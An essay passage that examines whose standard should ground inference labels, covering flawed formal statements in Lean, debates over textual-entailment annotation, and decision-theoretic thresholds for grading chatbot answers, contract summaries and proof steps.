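Even when the code does state the main theorem, someone has to check that it states it correctly. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. Xena gives a short Lean version that says, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The formal statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

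That mistake is fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If a coding error required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet the condition, and the statement would be vacuously true, like the conditionals that Ozeki and colleagues gave to models. Lean would accept a formally valid proof of it, but that proof would establish nothing about Fermat's equation.

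Some statements are too long to check at a glance. Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably make such an intricate theorem false, but the proof is weaker protection against a wrong definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

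Outside mathematics, the way an argument is translated into formulas can decide the answer. To check an argument about the badge rule, someone must first write the rule as a formula and choose between "if" and "only if". That choice determines whether the checker returns the plain reader's verdict or the logician's, and it returns either with equal certainty. The translation also mattered for the contracts, where the solver could use only the assumptions that a model had written into the formulas.

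A verified proof may also fail to give people what they want from a proof. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them and convinced himself. His objection is about whether a reader can follow the reasoning, which is one of the features Weber listed for a typical proof and which Lean doesn't test.

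Leading users of Lean are also wary of formalising everything in a hurry. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a poor one would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Hasty definitions could be one source of harm. If a shared library defines a term slightly wrongly, every later theorem that uses the term will inherit the mistake, and Lean will still accept the proofs.

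## Whose standard should ground the labels?

In 2005, Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch of the Palo Alto Research Center objected that PASCAL's definition of its new inference task was too loose. According to Kalouli and colleagues, they argued that the task should specify what world knowledge an inference may use, and that the labels should record what kind of inference each pair requires.

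A single label doesn't show whether an inference relies on the meanings of words, knowledge of the world or habits of conversation. For example, Korman and colleagues quote a pair from PASCAL's data in which the text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state, and the hypothesis is that Yemen's national language is Arabic. PASCAL labelled the pair as an entailment, but an Arab state could lack a national language, so the label relies on what readers know about countries. The step from "John bought a novel" to "John bought a book" needs only the meanings of the words, while the step from "most passengers survived" to "some died" relies on habits of conversation.

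Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, defended the single label the following year in *Robust Textual Inference* (2006). He described the task as drawing conclusions from any text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes. His practical aim was to match texts by meaning better than a keyword search can. Someone who wants to know what language people speak in Yemen probably doesn't care whether the answer comes from logic or geography. Kalouli and colleagues add that he wanted untrained annotators to label realistic examples without guidelines. Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding*. The title is fair, since marking an inference as dependent on world knowledge doesn't remove it from the data.

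The field never formally settled the question, but later large datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, mostly followed Manning. His approach is cheaper, and it tests systems against the judgments of the kind of people who will use them. Its drawback is that the labels don't separate inferences that need outside knowledge from those that don't, so a developer who later wants only the second kind has to label everything again.

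Manning later helped build a dataset that served both sides. *Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012) started from FactBank, a collection of news reports whose annotators had judged from the wording alone whether each event happened. For example, the wording of "United Widget said that its chairman resigned" leaves open whether the chairman resigned, because companies can say false things. The researchers asked ten ordinary readers about each of 642 FactBank sentences and encouraged them to read naturally. These readers often treated what someone "said" as something that had happened.

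Agreement (kappa) was 0.81 among FactBank's annotators and 0.53 among the ordinary readers. The gap overstates how much natural reading lowers agreement, because the researchers had deliberately included many of the uncertain sentences. The 642 sentences now have labels from both FactBank's annotators and Manning's ordinary readers, so a developer can use either set or study where they differ. This is close to what Zaenen and her colleagues had asked for.

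### Three inferences to test

The choice today is wider than the one in 2006, because labels now also train chatbots, contract tools and proof writers. Three invented examples help to compare the options:

- **A chat answer.** A rail company's notice says "Most trains to the coast will run on Sunday." A chatbot tells a passenger that some Sunday trains won't run, so she should check hers.
- **A contract summary.** A gym's contract says "Either party may end this agreement by giving 30 days' written notice." The summary tells the customer that she can cancel by emailing the gym 30 days ahead.
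- **A proof.** A proof that √2 is irrational contains the step "n² is even, so n is even", with no explanation.

There are at least five defensible views about whose standard should decide whether these inferences are acceptable.

| Standard | Chat answer | Contract summary | Proof step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended reader's | Accept | Probably accept | Accept for a mathematician, perhaps not for a beginner |
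| The relevant profession's | Accept, unless rail staff use "most" in a special way | Reject until someone checks what counts as notice | Accept |
| Formal validity | Reject | Reject | Accept, given the axioms of arithmetic |
| All judgements, as a distribution | Mostly accept | Split | Depends on who answers |
| Whichever suits the label's purpose | Accept as advice to a passenger | Reject as a statement of her rights | Accept in a research paper, perhaps not in a first textbook |

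### What the reader may conclude

The first view, Manning's, starts from the idea that an answer exists to inform somebody, so what matters is what that person can reasonably conclude from it.

This works well for the chat answer. A passenger who reads "most trains" will plan for some cancellations, and a chatbot that refused to draw that conclusion would be less useful. There is also evidence that readers distinguish between answers that a logician might treat as equivalent. In one version of their experiment, de Marneffe and colleagues merged "probably didn't happen" with "possibly happened" as logically equivalent, and the readers agreed with one another less. If a customer asks whether a further discount is possible, "possibly" leaves her hopeful, unlike "probably not", so a grader who treats the two replies as the same misses a difference that matters to her.

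But readers also overlook things and make mistakes, so what they conclude is a poor guide to what follows. This is partly why Korman and colleagues replaced "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring". In their example, Charles is enjoying a relaxing bath, and the hypothesis is that he doesn't have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. Most people have never heard of ablutophobia and wouldn't think about it, but they would be justified in inferring that Charles doesn't have it.

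The contract is a harder case. The customer may well be justified in thinking that an email counts as written notice, because emails are written. But if another clause requires a letter to head office, the gym can keep charging her, and an inference that meets the reader's standard will have harmed her.

A defender can reply that Jayaweera and Dorr describe Manning's reader as reasonable, attentive and informed, and that an attentive customer would look for other clauses about notice. This helps, but the more this reader knows about contracts, the more she resembles a lawyer. If she has to know how courts interpret notice clauses, the standard is no longer an ordinary reader's.

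### What the profession would accept

The second view is that labels should follow an expert's reading, such as the lawyer's. Some texts have consequences that depend on how experts treat them, regardless of what anyone else takes them to mean. The customer's right to cancel depends on what a court would decide, so a summary of her rights should be judged against a legal reading. Similarly, whether a paper has established a theorem is for mathematicians to judge.

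A profession can have a standard even if its members disagree at first reading. The five law students who scored simplified insurance clauses agreed barely more than they would have by chance, and mathematicians split over an elementary proof. But lawyers can resolve disagreements through courts and appeals, and mathematicians have referees and can ask an author to fill a gap. A labelling project could copy this by letting its experts argue before they settle on a label, although that costs much more than a vote.

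A more serious problem is that experts may approve words that mislead non-experts. To a doctor, "your test was negative" means that the test didn't find the disease, but an anxious patient may take "negative" to mean bad news. The doctor is right about what the laboratory report supports but may be a poor judge of what the sentence will convey to the patient.

Checking a summary therefore involves two questions: what the customer will take the summary to mean, and whether the contract supports that meaning. Only readers like her can answer the first, and the second is a matter for a lawyer, but a single label tends to merge them. The intended reader's standard and the profession's standard seem to conflict here mainly because people apply each one to both questions when it suits only one.

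Professional standards are least useful where no profession is involved. The wording of the notice about Sunday trains has no technical meaning unless the rail company gives it one. If staff routinely write "most" before they have a final timetable, an insider would know not to infer cancellations, but the passengers the notice is meant for wouldn't.

### Formal validity, and which logic

On the third view, a conclusion follows from its premises only if the argument is formally valid. Formal validity guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion, it doesn't vary with the audience, and a computer can check it once the argument is in formal language. It also requires people to state their hidden assumptions.

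This standard rejects too much everyday reasoning. It rules out the chat answer, the contract summary, and the step from "there are Algerians in Paris" to "there are Algerians in France", because the text doesn't include the fact that Paris is in France. Bos (2014), in *Is there a place for logic in recognizing textual entailment*, describes a logic-based entailment system with high precision and low recall, meaning that the entailments it found were usually right but it missed many. He attributes the misses to the lack of a systematic way to supply background knowledge. Current language models have plenty of background knowledge, but in the study of confidentiality contracts they sometimes left out necessary assumptions or added ones that the text didn't support.

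A logician can answer that validity should be judged relative to a list of agreed bridging assumptions, such as "Paris is in France" or "an email to the gym is written notice". But someone still has to decide whether the email assumption belongs on the list, which is a question of legal interpretation.

Formal validity can also be too loose a standard, because a jump from axioms straight to a distant theorem is valid. Korman and colleagues argue that entailment between texts, unlike validity, isn't transitive. A reader can see that each step of a long proof follows from the one before without seeing that the theorem follows from the axioms alone. If validity were the only test, a "proof" that stated only the axioms and the theorem would pass. A proof grader therefore needs both logic and some rule about how large a step a reader can follow.

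There is also more than one logic to choose from. In *Logical Pluralism* (2006), the philosophers JC Beall and Greg Restall argue that an argument is valid when its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true, and that "case" can be correctly defined in more than one way. In classical logic every case makes each statement either true or false, while in intuitionistic logic a case can leave a statement unsettled. Intuitionistic logic suits mathematicians who want a proof that something exists to show how to construct it.

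The difference affects real proofs. Suppose we want to show that some irrational numbers a and b make aᵇ rational. Let c = √2^√2, which is either rational or irrational.

1. If c is rational, take a = √2 and b = √2.
2. If c is irrational, take a = c and b = √2. Then aᵇ = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2.

A classical mathematician accepts this argument because one of the two cases must hold. An intuitionist does not accept it, because it leaves open which pair of numbers works. A pluralist holds that both verdicts can be correct, since they answer different questions about the argument.

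Logical pluralism supports the plain reader's inferences less than it might seem to. Beall and Restall accept more than one logic, but they still require a valid argument to guarantee its conclusion. "Most trains will run" doesn't guarantee that some won't, so they wouldn't count that inference as valid, even though a sensible person would make it.

It also doesn't settle whether a grader should pass or fail the proof about irrational numbers, and the grader can't do both. The philosopher Graham Priest raised a related objection. Suppose we know the premises are true, and the conclusion follows from them in one correct logic but not in another. It seems we should believe the conclusion, since one guarantee of its truth is enough. But then the more permissive logic determines what we should believe, and it's hard to see what role the other has.

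A pluralist can reply that truth isn't the only thing people want from a proof. A programmer who needs the actual numbers has good reason to fail an argument that doesn't supply them, even if she believes its conclusion. "Classically valid" and "constructive" can then be separate labels. This works well for a dataset, but if a reward model has to produce one score, somebody still has to decide how much each label counts.

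### Keeping every judgement

The fourth view is that it is a mistake to want one answer. Barbara Plank makes a general case for this in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), arguing that genuine differences between annotators matter when researchers collect data, train models and evaluate them. Perspectivist researchers, who treat annotators' differing viewpoints as information, often publish every individual label alongside or instead of the majority label. Jayaweera and Dorr take a perspectivist approach to NLI and cite research in which training on the spread of annotators' labels brought models closer to human judgements and made them better at predicting a single label.

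Some sentences seem to need more than one label. In one example from de Marneffe and colleagues, a campaign manager accuses a rival candidate of trying to exploit a doctor's murder for votes. Asked whether the candidate had tried to do so, five readers were certain he had, one thought it probable, three thought it possible and one thought the sentence left it open. Labelling the sentence "certain" because that was the most common answer would misrepresent how readers understood it. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts conclude that researchers should model such judgements as distributions, so by 2012 Manning was no longer defending a single label.

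The main weakness of a distribution is that it shows disagreement without explaining it. Jayaweera and Dorr make this criticism themselves, and accept that some of the variation is error. The distribution also depends on who answers. If half of a random sample of adults reject "n² is even, so n is even", the result mostly reflects how much mathematics they remember. We also can't judge a whole argument from the distributions for its steps, since a majority can accept every step and reject the conclusion.

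For the contract summary, if 80% of customers think an email is enough, the gym should expect a lot of emails, and whoever writes the summary should address the point. But that distribution is nearly useless for deciding whether email is valid notice, because customers' beliefs don't make it valid.

Perspectivists can reply that they keep all the judgements so that someone can settle such questions later, with the disagreement in view, rather than in the data. Storing only the majority label makes that impossible. This seems right as advice about what to store, but it leaves open whose judgement should count when the chatbot has to reply.

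### A standard for each label

The fifth view is that each label should have a stated purpose, which determines the standard. "Would a customer take this to mean that she can cancel by email?" and "Does the contract let her cancel by email?" become two labels, each with its standard recorded beside it. Zaenen and her colleagues wanted to sort inferences by what they draw on, such as word meaning or world knowledge. This view sorts them by the test that the judge applied. Annotators can learn that test in advance from their instructions, so they don't have to work out the source of each inference.

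This view can accommodate the other four. A label about what readers will understand can use plain reading, a label about legal effect can use legal reading, and either can store a distribution. It also avoids the single graded scale, from logic to nonsense, on which Kalouli and colleagues place everything. In their example, a woman is cutting a tomato. Under strict logic, it's neutral whether she is slicing it, because she could be cutting it into squares, but most people would probably say that she is. The label most people would give is the useful one for a search engine looking for cookery videos, while the strict label might be the useful one in a dispute over whether a chef followed a recipe that called for slices.

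One objection is that a purpose rarely picks out a single standard. "Help the user understand her contract" could support either a plain or a legal reading, and a developer could choose whichever gives better results and call that the purpose. A practical objection is that developers reuse data, so a label collected for search may end up training a contract tool.

Recording the standard answers the practical objection fairly well, since the next developer can see what the label meant and leave it out. People can still choose a convenient purpose, but others can see and criticise the choice. This view has the best case of the five, mainly because it stops people from using one label to answer several questions, though some of that advantage comes from leaving the hard choice to whoever sets the purpose.

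### How sure should a grader be?

Even with a fixed standard, a grader is often unsure whether a step meets it. Decision theory offers a rule for this. Let p be the probability that the step holds, C the cost of accepting a bad step and R the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and rejecting has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

p > C / (C + R)

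Suppose accepting a wrong summary would cost the gym's customer £80 in extra fees, while rejecting a correct one would cost her £4 for a phone call. The ratio is 20 to 1, so the threshold for accepting the summary is 20/21, or about 95%. For the passenger, rejecting a correct answer is the worse error. If the chatbot wrongly warns her about cancellations, she checks a timetable for nothing, but if a grader blocks a correct warning, she may be stranded. If being stranded is five times as bad as a needless check, the threshold for accepting the warning is 1/6, or about 17%.

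In a proof, one bad step can ruin the whole argument, so the consequences of a grading error depend on the whole argument, not on each step. If errors are independent, a grader who applied the 95% threshold to each step of a 50-step proof could accept a proof with only about an 8% chance of being sound.

The rule therefore gives a reason for being strict in one place and lenient in another, and sets the threshold that separates strict annotators from lenient ones. But someone must first decide what it means for a step to hold. Suppose a grader is 97% sure that a reasonable passenger may conclude from the notice about Sunday trains that some trains won't run. If that is what "holds" means, the chat answer passes at either threshold. If "holds" means that the notice guarantees cancellations, p is practically 0 and the answer fails at both. Graders who use these different meanings will still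 disagree about the answer, even if they weigh each kind of error correctly.

"Holds" should mean that the conclusion follows, not just that it is true. Otherwise, a grader who already knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true would have to accept a proof consisting only of the words "this is obvious". A conclusion can also be very likely without following. Korman and colleagues give the example of John, who enters a raffle with a million tickets. He has almost certainly lost, but they deny that the text entails this, because somebody wins and nothing in the text rules out John. They dropped the words "most probably true" from their definition to handle this case.

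Similar mistakes are easy to make in mathematics. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A reader who had seen only the first forty cases might be more than 95% sure that the formula always gives a prime. A mathematician would have rejected that claim even before seeing the counterexample, because forty cases don't prove it.

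The consequences of an error also depend on how a label is used. If a grader accepts an inference at the 17% threshold and records only "accept", nobody should reuse the label where the threshold is 95%. It would be better to record the standard and the grader's estimate of p, so that each user can apply their own threshold. People's estimates of p are often poorly calibrated, so a developer would need to check them against cases with known answers.

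### Who gets to choose?

Users, experts and developers each have a claim to set different parts of the standard. Users know best what an answer conveys to them. They also bear many of the consequences, so they have a good claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. A customer who would rather risk £80 than read her full gym contract is entitled to a quick answer, provided she knows it's a guess. Her claim is weaker when other people bear the risk. If she and the gym both rely on the same summary, neither should choose the standard alone.

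Experts have a claim to decide what a contract permits or whether a proof works, but that doesn't give them authority over how cautious the user should be. A lawyer, for example, may want every summary to mention every exception, but some of that caution protects the lawyer more than the client.

In practice, developers usually choose the standard, because they write the instructions and hire the labellers. They have legitimate reasons to want one workable rule, but they also have an interest in the result, because a looser test of what a source supports will lower a model's measured hallucination rate without any change in the model. Some developers will probably choose a looser test for that reason, so developers should at least disclose which standard they use, who chose it, and whose readings it follows.

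When the three disagree, changing the answer is sometimes better than choosing among them. The gym summary could say "You can cancel with 30 days' written notice, but check whether the gym accepts email." The customer will understand it, the lawyer has little to object to, and it no longer states the assumption the logician rejected. The chatbot could likewise say that the notice *suggests* some trains won't run. These answers are slightly longer, so a preference labeller who likes short answers may mark them down. This approach also can't work everywhere, since a proof that spelled out every assumption would be unreadable.

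Where rewording doesn't help, it seems reasonable to let experts decide what a specialised text supports, let intended readers decide what the answer conveys, and let developers choose among the remaining standards. This division is harder to defend in disputes about values. If a rule requires a chatbot to act for "humanity's benefit", no profession has the expertise to say what follows from it, and a developer who picks one reading risks the ambiguity collapse that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. A public body could decide instead, or the developer could leave the question open and have the chatbot say so.
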